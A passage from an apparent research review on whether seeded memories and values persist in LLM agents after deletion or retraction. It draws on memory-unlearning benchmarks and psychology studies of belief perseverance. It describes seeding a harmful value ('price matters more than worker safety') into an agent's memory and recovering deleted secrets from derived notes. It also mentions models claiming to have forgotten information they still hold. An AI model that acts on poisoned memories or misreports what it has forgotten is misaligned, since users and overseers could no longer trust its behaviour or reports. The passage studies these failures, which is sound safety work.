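Deletion also changes which unrelated entries the agent reads, because the next-best matches take the deleted entry's place in the search results. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, measured this in ChromaDB, a database that finds texts by similarity of meaning. Deleting a record moved the average position of the search results by a median of 0.1522, and in 53 of 54 comparisons this was more than the shift from deleting a neighbouring record. Even a perfect deletion causes some shift, because the deleted record no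 longer appears in the results. The right comparison is therefore with a store that never held the record. Mukkuzhi and colleagues could not observe such a store, so they used the neighbour's deletion instead, but a seeding experiment has one in the twin run. They also did not test whether an agent reading the retrieved text would choose differently.

### Why a search for the seed's wording misses the notes

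In the purchasing case, searching the store for the seed and deleting whatever matches could remove too little or too much. A search for "worker safety" may find nothing, while a search for "price" returns nearly everything, including the invoices that any purchasing agent would have recorded.

Searches by wording are unreliable even for names and addresses, which at least have a definite form. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) introduced ForgetEval, a test of whether memory stores correctly carry out commands to replace, release or purge a fact. It has 1,000 cases generated from templates and 385 adversarial ones. Each case writes facts to the store, issues the command and then runs a query. The store passes if the top ten results contain every required string and no forbidden one.

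Two stores, Lethe (which Yang built) and LangGraph's, passed over 99% of the template cases. Three stores that delete by fixed rules passed between 63% and 68% of the adversarial cases. They passed at most 5% of the cases in which the same identifier appeared with different capitalization, spacing or separators, and none of those in which a name appeared in another script.

How much a language model helped depended on where it was used in the system. Using one to rewrite facts as they entered the store completely solved the problem of varying forms, but didn't help with pairs such as alice@x and alice.smith@x, where the system has to delete one and keep the other. Using a model that identified which entries the command covered during deletion raised the overall pass rate to between 92 and 93%.

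Those results concern facts, but they suggest that a model searching by meaning would find more of the purchasing agent's notes than a keyword search would. ForgetEval could not confirm this in its present form, because a memory store that still returned "Rank bids by unit price" would pass a test that forbids the string "price matters more than worker safety".

A literal search cannot find a fact that is split between records. Saleh and colleagues stored the three parts of a secret code (a region, a word and a number) in separate records, with a public rule for joining them. None of the 1,248 memory states that the models read contained the whole code. After the deletion, the three models still rebuilt it when asked a single question in 62 to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

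Notes written by a model also vary in how much of the original wording they keep. In experiments by Ameur and colleagues, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into its notes and recorded the topic of 22. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the notes and the system erased only the originals, an attacker with access to all the files could still recover 67 of 71 secrets.

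The notes need to be searched even if the agent says it has forgotten the memory. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that language models failed to delete information even when they claimed to have forgotten it. Removing only the messages that match a deletion request was also not enough, because later messages depend on earlier ones. A note that seems harmless isn't necessarily safe to keep. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that a summary can look harmless to an automated check and still change how agents behave later.

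The alternative is to trace which notes the agent wrote with the seeded memory in its context, and delete or rewrite all of them regardless of their wording. Linera, the encryption scheme of Ameur and colleagues, does this, as does the replay method in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026). A later section on restoring an agent covers both.

### How much survives when only the original goes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, provide the clearest measurement of what derived notes retain. To test whether a deleted fact still leaks, they planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in 50 long chat histories, let a memory system process the conversations, and then deleted the codes in several ways. There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an agent that repeats one has almost certainly read it in memory.

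Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that the agent still reproduces word for word after deletion. The experimenters asked for each code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and tried a fake debugging command. They kept separate scores for the original turns and the summaries, and reported the higher:

$$\mathrm{FRS}_{\text{worst}} = \max(\mathrm{FRS}_{\text{raw}},\; \mathrm{FRS}_{\text{summary}})$$

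For the open model Gemma 3 12B, the scores were as follows.

| What the experimenters deleted | Memory of raw turns | Memory of key facts | Memory of one-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.79 | 0.21 | Not reported |
| The original turn only | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The original and its trace in the summary | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three methods in the bottom row all gave zero: rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation, removing the code from every layer of memory, and replacing the code with a "redacted" marker. GPT-4o-mini gave a similar result, scoring 0.22 for key-fact memory when only the original was deleted.

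It would be easy to read the 0.21 as "deletion is 79% effective", but the first row rules that out. When nobody deleted anything, the score for key-fact memory was also 0.21. The summaries had simply dropped most of the codes when the model wrote them, and deleting the original removed none of the rest. Taking the baseline as 0, the residual ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{0.21 - 0}{0.21 - 0} = 1$$

With raw turns only, the same deletion gives a ratio of $0/0.79 = 0$. Deleting the original worked completely when there were no notes, but did not work at all when the agent had written them. The estimates are rough because there are only 50 histories (the 95% interval around 0.21 runs from 0.15 to 0.26), but the difference between the two kinds of memory is far larger than this uncertainty.

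Rewriting the summary may be a less dependable fix than the zeros suggest. In their abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Chen and colleagues listed only full removal and redaction as reducing the residue to zero. The later text also lists rewriting.

Saleh and colleagues got their recovery rate of two thirds with an even simpler kind of note. Their "summary" joined the old records word for word, so the experiment tested whether a model would repeat a copy it could still read. When the memory held separate records and no summary, nothing could be recovered after deletion.

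They also tested what happens when the agent writes again after the deletion. In 76 cases, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had just recovered the deleted code from the summary. It gave the code again in a fresh session in 64 of these cases when it could not save its answer, and in all 76 when it could. Saving raised this rate little or not at all for two other models. The purchasing agent would write a new summary each week with the old policy in view, so notes carrying the seed's influence could keep accumulating after the seed was gone. A filter that blocks new copies would stop this growth, but in these experiments it left the existing summary as readable as before.

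### Requests that never lead to a deletion

The experiments so far deleted a known record directly, but users of a real assistant usually have to ask it to forget something. BEMULA, the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests these requests using 50 long simulated conversations that contain 135 of them in total. A request may target a single fact, several facts, a whole category such as everything medical, a period of time, an old value that the user wants to replace, or a conclusion that the user never stated but the agent could infer.

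A system that never stored a fact will look as though it has forgotten it. To separate the two, each conversation has a control version, identical turn by turn except that small talk replaces the requests and the agent's confirmations. For question $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the system passes after the request, for instance by saying that it no longer has the information, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it answered correctly in the control version. The score is

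$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i \wedge c_i$$

which is 1 only if both are 1. If a user asks the agent to forget a home address, an agent that has no address in either version scores 0. It has to give the address in the control version and withhold it in the other.

In the terms of the residual ratio, this control is the seeded agent that keeps its memory, which AfterDeleteBench lacks.

No system passed more than 1.5% of requests, and most passed none. Passing is hard because a system has to correctly answer every question about the request, including questions that try to extract the fact through role play or guessing games, and every question about unrelated facts in the same conversation. If a system had an independent 80% chance of answering each of twelve questions correctly, it would pass only 7% of requests.

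With GPT-5.6-Luna as its language model, mem0 recalled 89.7% of the target facts in the control version, but was credited with forgetting only 8.5% after the request to forget them. Its wrong answers usually contained the fact verbatim.

Such failures are weak evidence about derived notes, because most deletion requests never removed anything from the store. A basic retrieval system saved the request as another conversation turn and kept the original. Another system compressed each stretch of conversation once and never edited the result. An experimenter who deletes the seeded entry from the database avoids this problem, so they should not expect results as bad as BEMULA's.

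Apart from requests about a period of time, systems had the most trouble with requests to forget a whole category, where the relevant information is spread across many entries. On these two types of request, only one memory system, LangMem, and a model that read the whole conversation ever scored above 30% for forgetting. The category failures are more relevant to values, because asking the purchasing agent to forget that it ever preferred price to safety would be a category request.

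Systems can also delete too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem had the best forgetting score of the memory systems (37.9%) but scored only 20% on facts that nobody had asked it to forget. If a purchasing agent lost its delivery records and fabric quality notes along with the seeded memory, its choices might differ from baseline for reasons unrelated to price or safety.

### Whether a value would survive better than a fact

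A random code makes scoring simple because an agent either repeats it or doesn't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that real deletion requests concern meaningful information, which a model can paraphrase. Values are an extreme case of such information, and there are reasons to expect them to persist either more or less than a code would.

A value can spread to other entries, which is one reason to expect more of it to survive deletion. *MemCut* (2026) studied 456 facts and found that only 1.8% of the evidence for them was in the session where the user explicitly disclosed the fact. Deleting that disclosure and everything derived from it reduced what the assistant could answer by 12 to 50 percentage points, but 85 to 99% of the facts could still be recovered from the rest of the store, compared with 94 to 100% before deletion. Searching for related entries and deleting those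 too left 48 to 86% recoverable, even though ten well-chosen deletions would have removed all the marked evidence for any one fact.

A seeding experiment is designed to detect a slightly different kind of residue. A user who talks about school runs and parents' evenings reveals that she has children even if she never says so. An agent that never received the disclosure could make the same inference, so the inference is part of its baseline. A false seeded value has no such independent support at first, but the agent creates some by acting on it. Every summary that records an order from the cheapest factory is more evidence that the company puts price first, and the twin agent would have fewer of these summaries. If a seeded value scattered through the store like the facts in *MemCut*, most of what remained would count as true residue.

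Summaries may also preserve a value better than they preserve a code. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, switching from raw turns to key facts cut Gemma's average rate of leaking codes from 0.73 to 0.29, but its score on questions that required knowledge of the user fell only from 0.57 to 0.52. A model that summarises a conversation keeps what seems likely to be useful later, and "puts price first" looks more useful than a random string. If so, a residue score based on codes would understate how much of a seeded value gets into the notes. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions about users covered ordinary facts as well as preferences and the scoring was more lenient than the word-for-word test for codes.

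An agent can even strengthen a preference when it rewrites it as a note. Liang and colleagues' agents mostly turned "prioritize speed here", said about one small task, into a standing goal. Those notes came from something a user had said, and nobody deleted the original conversation to test the effect of the notes alone.

A vague summary may instead dilute a value. "Ordered from Factory C, lowest unit price" records a choice without giving a reason for it. A model that reads the line later could treat it as a fact about that week and go back to weighing safety as it normally would. If each rewriting kept 60% of the shift (an invented figure), a note three rewritings away from the seed would carry $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$ of it. But the agent would normally read several notes at once, so their effects might add up.

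Saleh and colleagues tested a crude form of dilution by leaving the number out of the stored code. No model ever gave the complete code, so the exact-match score was zero, but the two remaining parts still appeared in 66 to 100% of cases. A code with a missing part is wrong, but a weakened preference for low prices can still determine which factory an agent picks when the options are close, so scores that count only complete recovery cannot be carried over to values.

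*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* separates content that remains readable, material from which someone could reconstruct what was deleted, and continuing influence on decisions. Chen, Saleh and their colleagues measured the first two for facts, and *MemCut* also measured reconstruction. The question about values concerns influence on decisions, for which there is little evidence. Ameur and colleagues cite behavioural analyses as showing that deleted memories keep influencing later answers, but they don't say how large the influence is, and it could come from a remembered fact rather than a value. None of these experiments tested a seeded value, so none shows how much a value weakens from one rewriting to the next.

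To extend the test design described earlier, an experimenter could delete the seed, start a new session, remove different notes from each copy of the agent, and then offer all the copies the same bids. To measure dilution, one copy would keep only the summaries that the agent wrote directly from the seed, and another would keep only a policy written from those summaries after the seed was deleted. To find out which notes influence the agent, the experimenter would have to remove them in groups as well as one at a time. If the policy and the summaries are each enough to tilt the agent towards the cheapest factory, removing only one of them won't change its choice, so single removals would make both look harmless.

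## Why people go on using information that has been withdrawn

An experimenter can delete an entry from an agent's store, but a psychologist can only tell people that information was false, and they still remember it. Research on people therefore bears on retraction, and to some extent on contradiction, but not on deletion. Psychologists have spent fifty years measuring what remains after a retraction, sometimes against a comparison group that never received the information. The experiments below all measured beliefs about matters such as what caused a fire, rather than values. A later section covers attitudes that outlast corrected beliefs.

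### False feedback and invented firefighters

Psychologists who deceive participants explain the deception afterwards, a step called debriefing. It is supposed to leave people as they were before the experiment, though Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that few studies have checked whether it does.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports an early test of whether people go on using withdrawn information. In two experiments, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters described the task as a test of social sensitivity and then gave false feedback, for example that a participant had done much better or much worse than the average student. Some participants later received a standard debriefing, which said that the feedback was random and unrelated to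 their performance. Others received a "process" debriefing, which also explained how an impression can persist after the evidence for it has gone.

Ross and colleagues found that false feedback still influenced how people rated their ability and how well they expected to do next time, even after they had understood and accepted a standard debriefing that withdrew the feedback. Observers who had watched both the feedback and the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the participants. This is *belief perseverance*, the survival of a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. A process debriefing, which also warned people about the feedback's after-effects, worked better and was generally enough to correct the participants' views of themselves.

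People may have personal reasons to hold on to feedback about themselves, so Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose a question in which their participants had no stake: whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. In the first experiment, Stanford undergraduates read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw each man's answers to a risk-preference test. For half of the students, the successful man had chosen the risky options, and for the other half, the cautious ones. All the students wrote an explanation of the pattern they had found. Two thirds then learned that the experimenters had made up the evidence and had decided at random which pattern each student would see. A separate control group never saw a pattern.

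The students estimated what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' answers would be risky. Each score below is the estimate for successful firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, and the last column applies the residual ratio to these scores.

| Pattern in the invented cases | Not debriefed ($S$) | Debriefed ($R$) | Never told ($B$) | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
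| Risk-takers succeed | 51.8 | 36.0 | 25.5 | 0.40 |
| Cautious men succeed | −14.2 | −1.3 | 25.5 | 0.68 |

Two other measures, based on predictions about new trainees and new test questions, give ratios between 0.55 and 0.82. Each ratio is rough because the groups had only 10 or 20 members, but a substantial part of the shift remained in every case.

Some of this persistence could be reasonable. A student who reads about a bold firefighter may realise that firefighting calls for boldness, and that reasoning still holds after the student learns the case was made up. Anderson and colleagues accept this for any individual student. But they point out that the two groups' beliefs differed from the control group's in opposite directions, and the true relation cannot be both more positive and more negative than people had assumed.

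The second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation had helped the belief to survive. Half of the debriefed students had explained the pattern first and half had not. There was no never-told group, so the residual ratio has to come from the gap between students who saw opposite patterns. For those who wrote an explanation, the gap on the main measure was 74.3 points after debriefing, compared with 111.4 points in students whom nobody debriefed:

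$$\rho_{\text{gap}} = \frac{R_{+} - R_{-}}{S_{+} - S_{-}} = \frac{39.0 - (-35.3)}{54.0 - (-57.4)} \approx 0.67$$

| Measure | Share of the gap left, explanation written | Share of the gap left, no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in risky answers | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Predictions for new trainees | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Predictions for new test questions | 0.84 | 0.45 |

Explaining the pattern significantly increased perseverance when Anderson and colleagues combined the three measures, but not on the first measure alone. The figures in the middle column may be somewhat too high because the undebriefed students had not written explanations. If explaining also strengthens a belief that nobody has challenged, the denominator should have been larger.

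Anderson and colleagues suggest that an explanation becomes independent of the evidence that prompted it. A student who has written that good firefighters must take risks to save people has a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on either of the two men. In the first experiment, students who wrote a general principle of this kind held on to their belief more than students who only restated the cases. The second experiment found a correlation in the same direction, but it was not significant.

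Withdrawing the seeded memory likewise doesn't refute the purchasing agent's supplier policy, but an experimenter can delete the policy, which isn't possible with the student's explanation.

### The warehouse fire

Corrections often arrive partway through a story, for example when a news outlet changes its account of an accident. Johnson and Seifert (1994) designed an experiment around this situation that psychologists still use. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated part of it online with the original materials. Participants read 15 short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Message 6 implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders were to blame. In message 13, participants learn that there were no such materials in the building. They then answer questions such as what could have caused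 the explosions, and coders count the answers in which participants blame the paint or the cylinders.

The residual ratio can be calculated from the scores of three groups in such experiments. $B$ is the score of people who never read about the cylinders, $S$ is the score of people who read about them without a correction, and $R$ is the score of people who read both the claim and the correction. According to Connor Desai and Reimers, $R$ is usually above $B$ and either below $S$ or indistinguishable from it. The residual ratio is therefore usually above 0 and sometimes close to 1.

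People go on reasoning from information after someone has retracted it, which is called the *continued influence effect*. It appears even in people who remember the correction. Someone who knows there were no gas cylinders may still mention them when asked about the explosions, which is why the experiment relies on indirect questions. An agent might likewise acknowledge a retraction when questioned and still choose suppliers as it did before.

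Some studies leave out the group that is never told the information. Connor Desai and Reimers found that a correction clearly reduced references to the paint and cylinders among their 78 participants, but without that group they could not measure how much the withdrawn information still influenced people.

Meta-analyses by Chan and colleagues (2017) and Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled the results of many experiments, with material ranging from stories to advertising and scientific retractions. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis cite both for the conclusion that corrections do not fully correct beliefs. They also discuss a more extreme result, in which a correction makes people believe the false claim more strongly (a ratio above 1). Most attempts to reproduce that result have failed.

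### Three explanations for the effect

Psychologists disagree about why the effect occurs, and more than one explanation may be right.

According to the *retrieval* account, people store both the claim and the correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. In support of this, people rely more on the withdrawn claim when it is more familiar and when they remember the correction less well.

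On the *model-updating* account, the problem arises earlier, during reading. Readers build a mental model of the event that includes their own inferences. If the gas cylinders explain the explosions and the fumes, removing the cylinders from the model leaves both without a cause. Readers may prefer a complete but wrong model to one with a gap, and so revise theirs only partly.

A reader may also *disbelieve* the correction. "There were no gas cylinders" doesn't explain why anyone reported them, so a reader may see no reason to trust the later message more than the earlier one. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the correction is mistaken would be sensible to keep some belief in the cylinders. Gonçalves and colleagues warn that some published cases of continued influence could be rational in this way, depending on how the experimenters presented the retraction.

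The evidence that people disbelieve the correction is mixed. After the firefighter experiments, the students could describe the debriefing accurately and none expressed suspicion that it was untrue, but they thought the pattern they had studied was the real one. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested the idea more directly by presenting the warehouse fire to 365 people as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, while others also learned that the original claim had been an honest mistake or a deliberate lie. If people had kept relying on the claim because they were unsure of its origin, the added explanation should have reduced that reliance. The study found no evidence that it did, either in this story or in a second one about a van crash.

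*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) showed that it matters who makes a correction, although its experiment was designed mainly to test how readers update their mental models. According to the paper, no earlier study of the continued influence effect had measured those models. The 435 participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died in the river. One reporter said that a pharmaceutical company had dumped chemicals, and another later withdrew the accusation. Each reporter was either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger with a record of misleading people.

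Half of the participants learned about each reporter's record just before reading that reporter's statement, and the other half learned about it after reading the statement and answering nine questions about the event. Participants answered these questions once after the accusation and again after the retraction, which showed how much their understanding of the event relied on the accusation. After a 45-minute delay, everyone rated six statements about the company's responsibility.

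The timing made it possible to test the retrieval account against the model-updating account. By the end, every participant had known both reporters' records for at least 45 minutes. If people made their final judgement by recalling the two statements and weighing the sources, the records should have affected both halves of the sample. If they relied on a model they had built while reading, the records should have affected only those who knew them while reading.

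The results supported model updating. When readers knew the records in advance, a credible accuser raised final agreement with the accusation by 0.35 on a standardised scale, and a credible retractor lowered it by 0.32. When readers learned the records late, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, neither distinguishable from zero. Hey and colleagues acknowledge that the late readers might have failed to recall the records at the final test, but think this unlikely.

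Changes in readers' models accounted for only 0.08 of the 0.32 reduction from a credible retractor, and the other 0.24 did not depend on the updated model. The model readers had formed before the retraction also directly predicted their final answers, about as strongly as the updated one did. Hey and colleagues infer that the retraction created a new version of the model and left the old one accessible. This fits a theory they cite, that people cannot delete information once it is encoded in long-term memory.

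Hey and colleagues randomly assigned the reporters' records and the timing, but they could only measure readers' mental models, so a general readiness to blame companies might explain part of the link between those models and the final answers. They also used only one story. Every participant read both the accusation and the retraction, so the experiment helps explain why the effect is stronger in some conditions than in others but gives no residual ratio.

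### What makes a correction work better

If people keep using a withdrawn claim because removing it leaves the event without a cause, a correction that supplies another cause should work better. In the warehouse story, an extra message can point to arson. Earlier studies reviewed by Hey and colleagues found that an alternative cause weakens the claim's influence but often doesn't eliminate it. The 2018 replication by Connor Desai and Reimers did not confirm that an alternative cause helps. Its data were nearly three times as likely if the arson message added nothing as if it helped, which is weak evidence either way, and the two groups had only 21 and 25 people.

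A correction can also repeat the original claim, for example by saying that officials first reported arson and have now ruled it out. Some psychologists worried that repetition would make the false claim more familiar and so more believable. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the available evidence suggests the opposite. In a 2017 study by Ecker and colleagues, retractions that explicitly reminded readers of the original claim reduced their continued reliance on it more than retractions that did not. This is probably because readers who see the claim and the correction together notice that they conflict.

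Wong and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 74 students reading pairs of short news articles. Retractions took more effort to read than ordinary text. Students read faster overall when the retraction reminded them of the withdrawn claim, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the reminder made the new information easier to integrate. Without a reminder, students who read more slowly seemed to be less influenced by the withdrawn claim, though this result is tentative. Retractions with and without the reminder also gave a different cause, so a reminder that only says the old claim is false might work less well.

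An experimenter could easily add a reminder to an agent's memory by writing the retraction into the seeded entry. An alternative cause is harder to supply for a seeded value, because a value such as "Price matters more than worker safety" doesn't explain an event, although it may explain why the agent placed its earlier orders.

### Retractions compared with equivalent new evidence

When a test uses a story about a fire or a fish, nobody can calculate how much a reader ought to believe after the correction. Gonçalves and colleagues solved this problem with a game of chance, in which they could calculate exactly how much a retraction should change a person's belief.

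A computer puts five balls in a box. One is the "truth ball", which is yellow or blue with equal probability, and the other four are "noise balls", two of each colour. The participant has to estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. The computer draws a ball, shows its colour but not its type, and returns it to the box. If the truth ball is yellow, three of the five balls are yellow, and if it is blue, only two are. After one yellow draw, the probability that the truth ball is yellow is therefore

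$$P(\text{truth yellow} \mid \text{yellow draw}) = \frac{3/5}{3/5 + 2/5} = 0.60$$

A blue draw next would bring the probability back to 0.50. Suppose the computer then picks one of the two draws at random, the blue one, and reveals that it was a noise ball. This retraction makes the blue draw uninformative, so the probability should return to 0.60. A second yellow draw in place of the retraction would also have raised it to 0.60. Gonçalves and colleagues could therefore compare a retraction with never having seen the draw and with seeing a new draw of the opposite colour, both of which should lead to the same probability.

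The main version of the experiment had 366 participants, who each played 32 rounds and earned more for accurate estimates. Their beliefs moved about half as far after a retraction as after an equivalent new draw. In the example, that would leave them near 0.55 instead of 0.60.

After a retraction, estimates were still an average of 3.2 percentage points away from what they would have been if the person had never seen the withdrawn draw. A new draw moved estimates by 7.4 points on average, so about $3.2/7.4 \approx 0.43$ of a draw's effect remained after it was withdrawn. The figure is about 0.54 on the log-odds scale, which Gonçalves and colleagues prefer because each draw should shift beliefs by the same amount on that scale, whatever a person believed before.

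The design excludes several of the usual explanations. The balls were not part of a story, so retracting a draw left no causal gap, and participants had no reason to care which colour was right. Forgetting is also an unlikely cause, since the earlier draws stayed on the screen in the main version, with the retracted one marked as noise. The result also held in a version that hid past draws. It held again when participants gave an estimate only at the end of each round, so they were not simply defending an earlier answer. The effect was at least as strong among participants who seemed to understand the task better.

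Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the result to the complexity of retractions. A yellow draw is direct evidence about the colour of the truth ball, but "That draw was noise" is informative about it only when the participant combines it with the colour of the withdrawn draw and works out what to subtract. People took longer over retractions, and their estimates were less accurate and more variable. They did better when the computer retracted the most recent draw, since they could go back to their previous estimate.

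The difference matters when choosing whether to retract a seeded memory or contradict it. In this game, new evidence pointing the other way shifted people's beliefs about twice as far as a retraction of equal weight. Those weights could be calculated from the box, but nobody knows how strong an opposing entry must be to offset a seeded value exactly. An entry that is too strong would push the agent past its baseline.

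### Which explanations could apply to a language model

The complexity account applies most easily to language models. Participants in the ball game had all the information they needed in front of them, as a model does when its context contains both the seeded entry and the notice withdrawing it. The model still has to work out what follows from the notice, including which of its other entries deserve less trust. The disbelief account could also apply, because a model that reads two conflicting statements can only use their wording, labels and order to decide which to trust. The causal gap could apply too. If the purchasing agent's order history is full of purchases from the cheapest factory, the withdrawn preference for low prices may still be the best explanation of that history in the text.

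The retrieval account applies to AI agents in a different form. Nobody can inspect why a person fails to recall a correction, but a developer can check the retrieval log to see whether the agent's software returned the seeded entry without the withdrawal notice.

A system with fixed weights has no direct counterpart to a mental model that lasts for 45 minutes in someone's head, but a note the agent wrote before the retraction can serve the same function. Order might also matter within a single context. In most current language models, the internal representation of each word depends only on the words before it, so a warning placed after the seeded entry cannot change how the model represented that entry, only how it uses the entry in later text. The experiment by Hey and colleagues suggests a simple test in which the same warning comes before the entry in one copy of the agent and after it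 in another.

Other parts of the explanations for people's behavior depend on human memory or feelings. A model does not become more familiar with a claim between sessions unless something adds copies of it to the memory store, and it has no self-image to protect from a bad score on a test of social sensitivity. Some psychologists also think people leave a mental model unrevised to avoid discomfort, but that discomfort has no established equivalent in an AI model.

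## Retracting or contradicting a memory that the model can still read

A retraction reaches a language model as one more piece of text. The seeded entry is still in the input, and a notice such as "The entry about price and worker safety was false" stands next to it. Write $s$ for the seeded entry, $r$ for the notice and $x$ for everything else the model reads. The agents being compared then draw their outputs from

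$$\underbrace{p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}_{\text{baseline}} \qquad \underbrace{p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, x)}_{\text{seeded}} \qquad \underbrace{p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, r, x)}_{\text{retracted}}$$

Deleting $s$ before the agent has written any notes makes its input identical to the baseline. Retraction leaves $s$ in the input and adds $r$, so baseline behavior is no longer guaranteed. The agent may still behave exactly as it would have at baseline, but only if the model infers from $r$ that it should disregard $s$. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes why that is difficult. A model processes its whole prompt as one sequence with shared attention, so material from an earlier task can influence a later answer without any change in the weights.

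### Where a retraction can go wrong

The agent's software may retrieve the seeded entry without the notice. Let $q$ be the share of decisions in which the notice comes along with the seed, and let $\rho_r$ be the residual ratio when the model reads both. If the seed always reaches the model, the overall ratio is

$$\rho = (1 - q) + q\,\rho_r$$

Suppose the notice is retrieved with the seeded memory 70% of the time ($q = 0.7$), and the model keeps 40% of the shift when it reads both ($\rho_r = 0.4$). The overall ratio is then $0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58$. Even if the notice removed the whole shift whenever the model read it, the ratio would still be 0.30. An experimenter who logs retrieval can estimate $q$ and $\rho_r$ separately. Writing the notice into the seeded entry raises $q$ to 1 but may not lower $\rho_r$.

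Retraction notices in scientific publishing can similarly fail to reach the reader. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Working offline, with only their training to rely on, the models wrongly described 82 to 88% of the articles as unretracted.

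A model can also read the notice but fail to change behavior that came from the seeded entry. The purchasing agent might accept that the entry was false and still rank bids by unit price, because the notice doesn't mention the supplier policy.

Finally, a notice that repeats the old claim adds another copy of it to the context. The evidence that repetition strengthens a claim in language models is mixed and comes from old models. GPT-3 (2020) rated statements as more truthful when it had already seen them. But *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* (Capuano, Boschert and Kaup, 2025) found that ChatGPT-3.5 was less likely to recall information that a text had negated. Neither result concerns a retracted preference, so an experimenter would do best to compare notices that repeat the seeded sentence with notices that identify it only by its date.

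### When a notice declares the old entry wrong

In the warehouse-fire experiment, which Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) set out to replicate in *I know It's false*, people keep reasoning from a claim after it has been withdrawn. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) includes a much simpler test of the same kind on nine language models. A typical item reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then continues the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, the first sentence is about a dinner, so the model has still read "Thursday" but was never told that the meeting was on that day.

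The measure is the difference between the two versions in the log-odds of the old answer:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(\text{Thursday})}{p(\text{Monday})}\bigg|_{\text{meeting}} - \;\log\frac{p(\text{Thursday})}{p(\text{Monday})}\bigg|_{\text{dinner}}$$

Across 200 items, predictions shifted towards the withdrawn value by 0.6 to 2.3 nats (units of log-odds) in eight of the nine models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The odds of the old answer were therefore about 1.8 to 10 times higher than in the control. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose predictions shifted away from the withdrawn value, making the old answer less likely than in the control.

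A shift of this size need not change the answer. If the odds of "Thursday" were 1 to 1,000 in the control (an invented figure), multiplying them by ten would give 1 to 100, and the model would still almost always say "Monday". The same shift matters more when a decision is close. An agent that picks the safer of two factories half the time would pick it only 9% of the time after a shift of 2.3 nats against it, and 35% of the time after a shift of 0.6. Nobody has shown that a retracted value shifts the odds as much as a retracted weekday, but if it does, an agent could pass every direct question about a retracted memory and still place different orders.

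The same experiment traced how the old value reached the answer. Attention is the step in which a model draws on earlier words to process the current one, and researchers can block it between chosen positions. In six of the models, the old value still influenced the answer when the researchers blocked the answer's attention to the old statement, but not when they blocked attention to it from every later position. The old value therefore reached the answer through the words that followed the statement, including the correction. An instruction at the end of the prompt comes too late to stop this, whereas if the statement is deleted, the model processes all the later words without it.

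These figures give $R - B$, the distance from the control after correction. Calculating a residual ratio would also require the effect of the first statement without a correction.

Correcting a weekday requires little inference. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which a correction changes what follows from other evidence. In one of its two tasks, the model gets a list of possible rules and then sees sets of three numbers, each labeled YES or NO for whether it fits the hidden rule. After each set, the model must list every rule that remains possible. For example, if [3, 8, 1] is labeled YES, "ascending order" is ruled out and "sum greater than 10" remains. If a later message corrects the label to NO, "ascending order" becomes possible again (unless other evidence excludes it) and "sum greater than 10" is ruled out.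 The other task works the same way with faults in an electrical circuit. A program computes the correct list at every turn, so no judge has to interpret the answers.

The table gives the share of test cases in which the model's list was wrong on the turn when the correction was given. The prompt included instructions to keep track of valid evidence and to restore rules or faults when a correction removed the evidence against them. The training rewarded correct lists.

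| Model and method | Rule task | Circuit task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no help | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | 80.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the rule task | 2.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no help | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompt | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the rule task | 8.0% | 21.4% |

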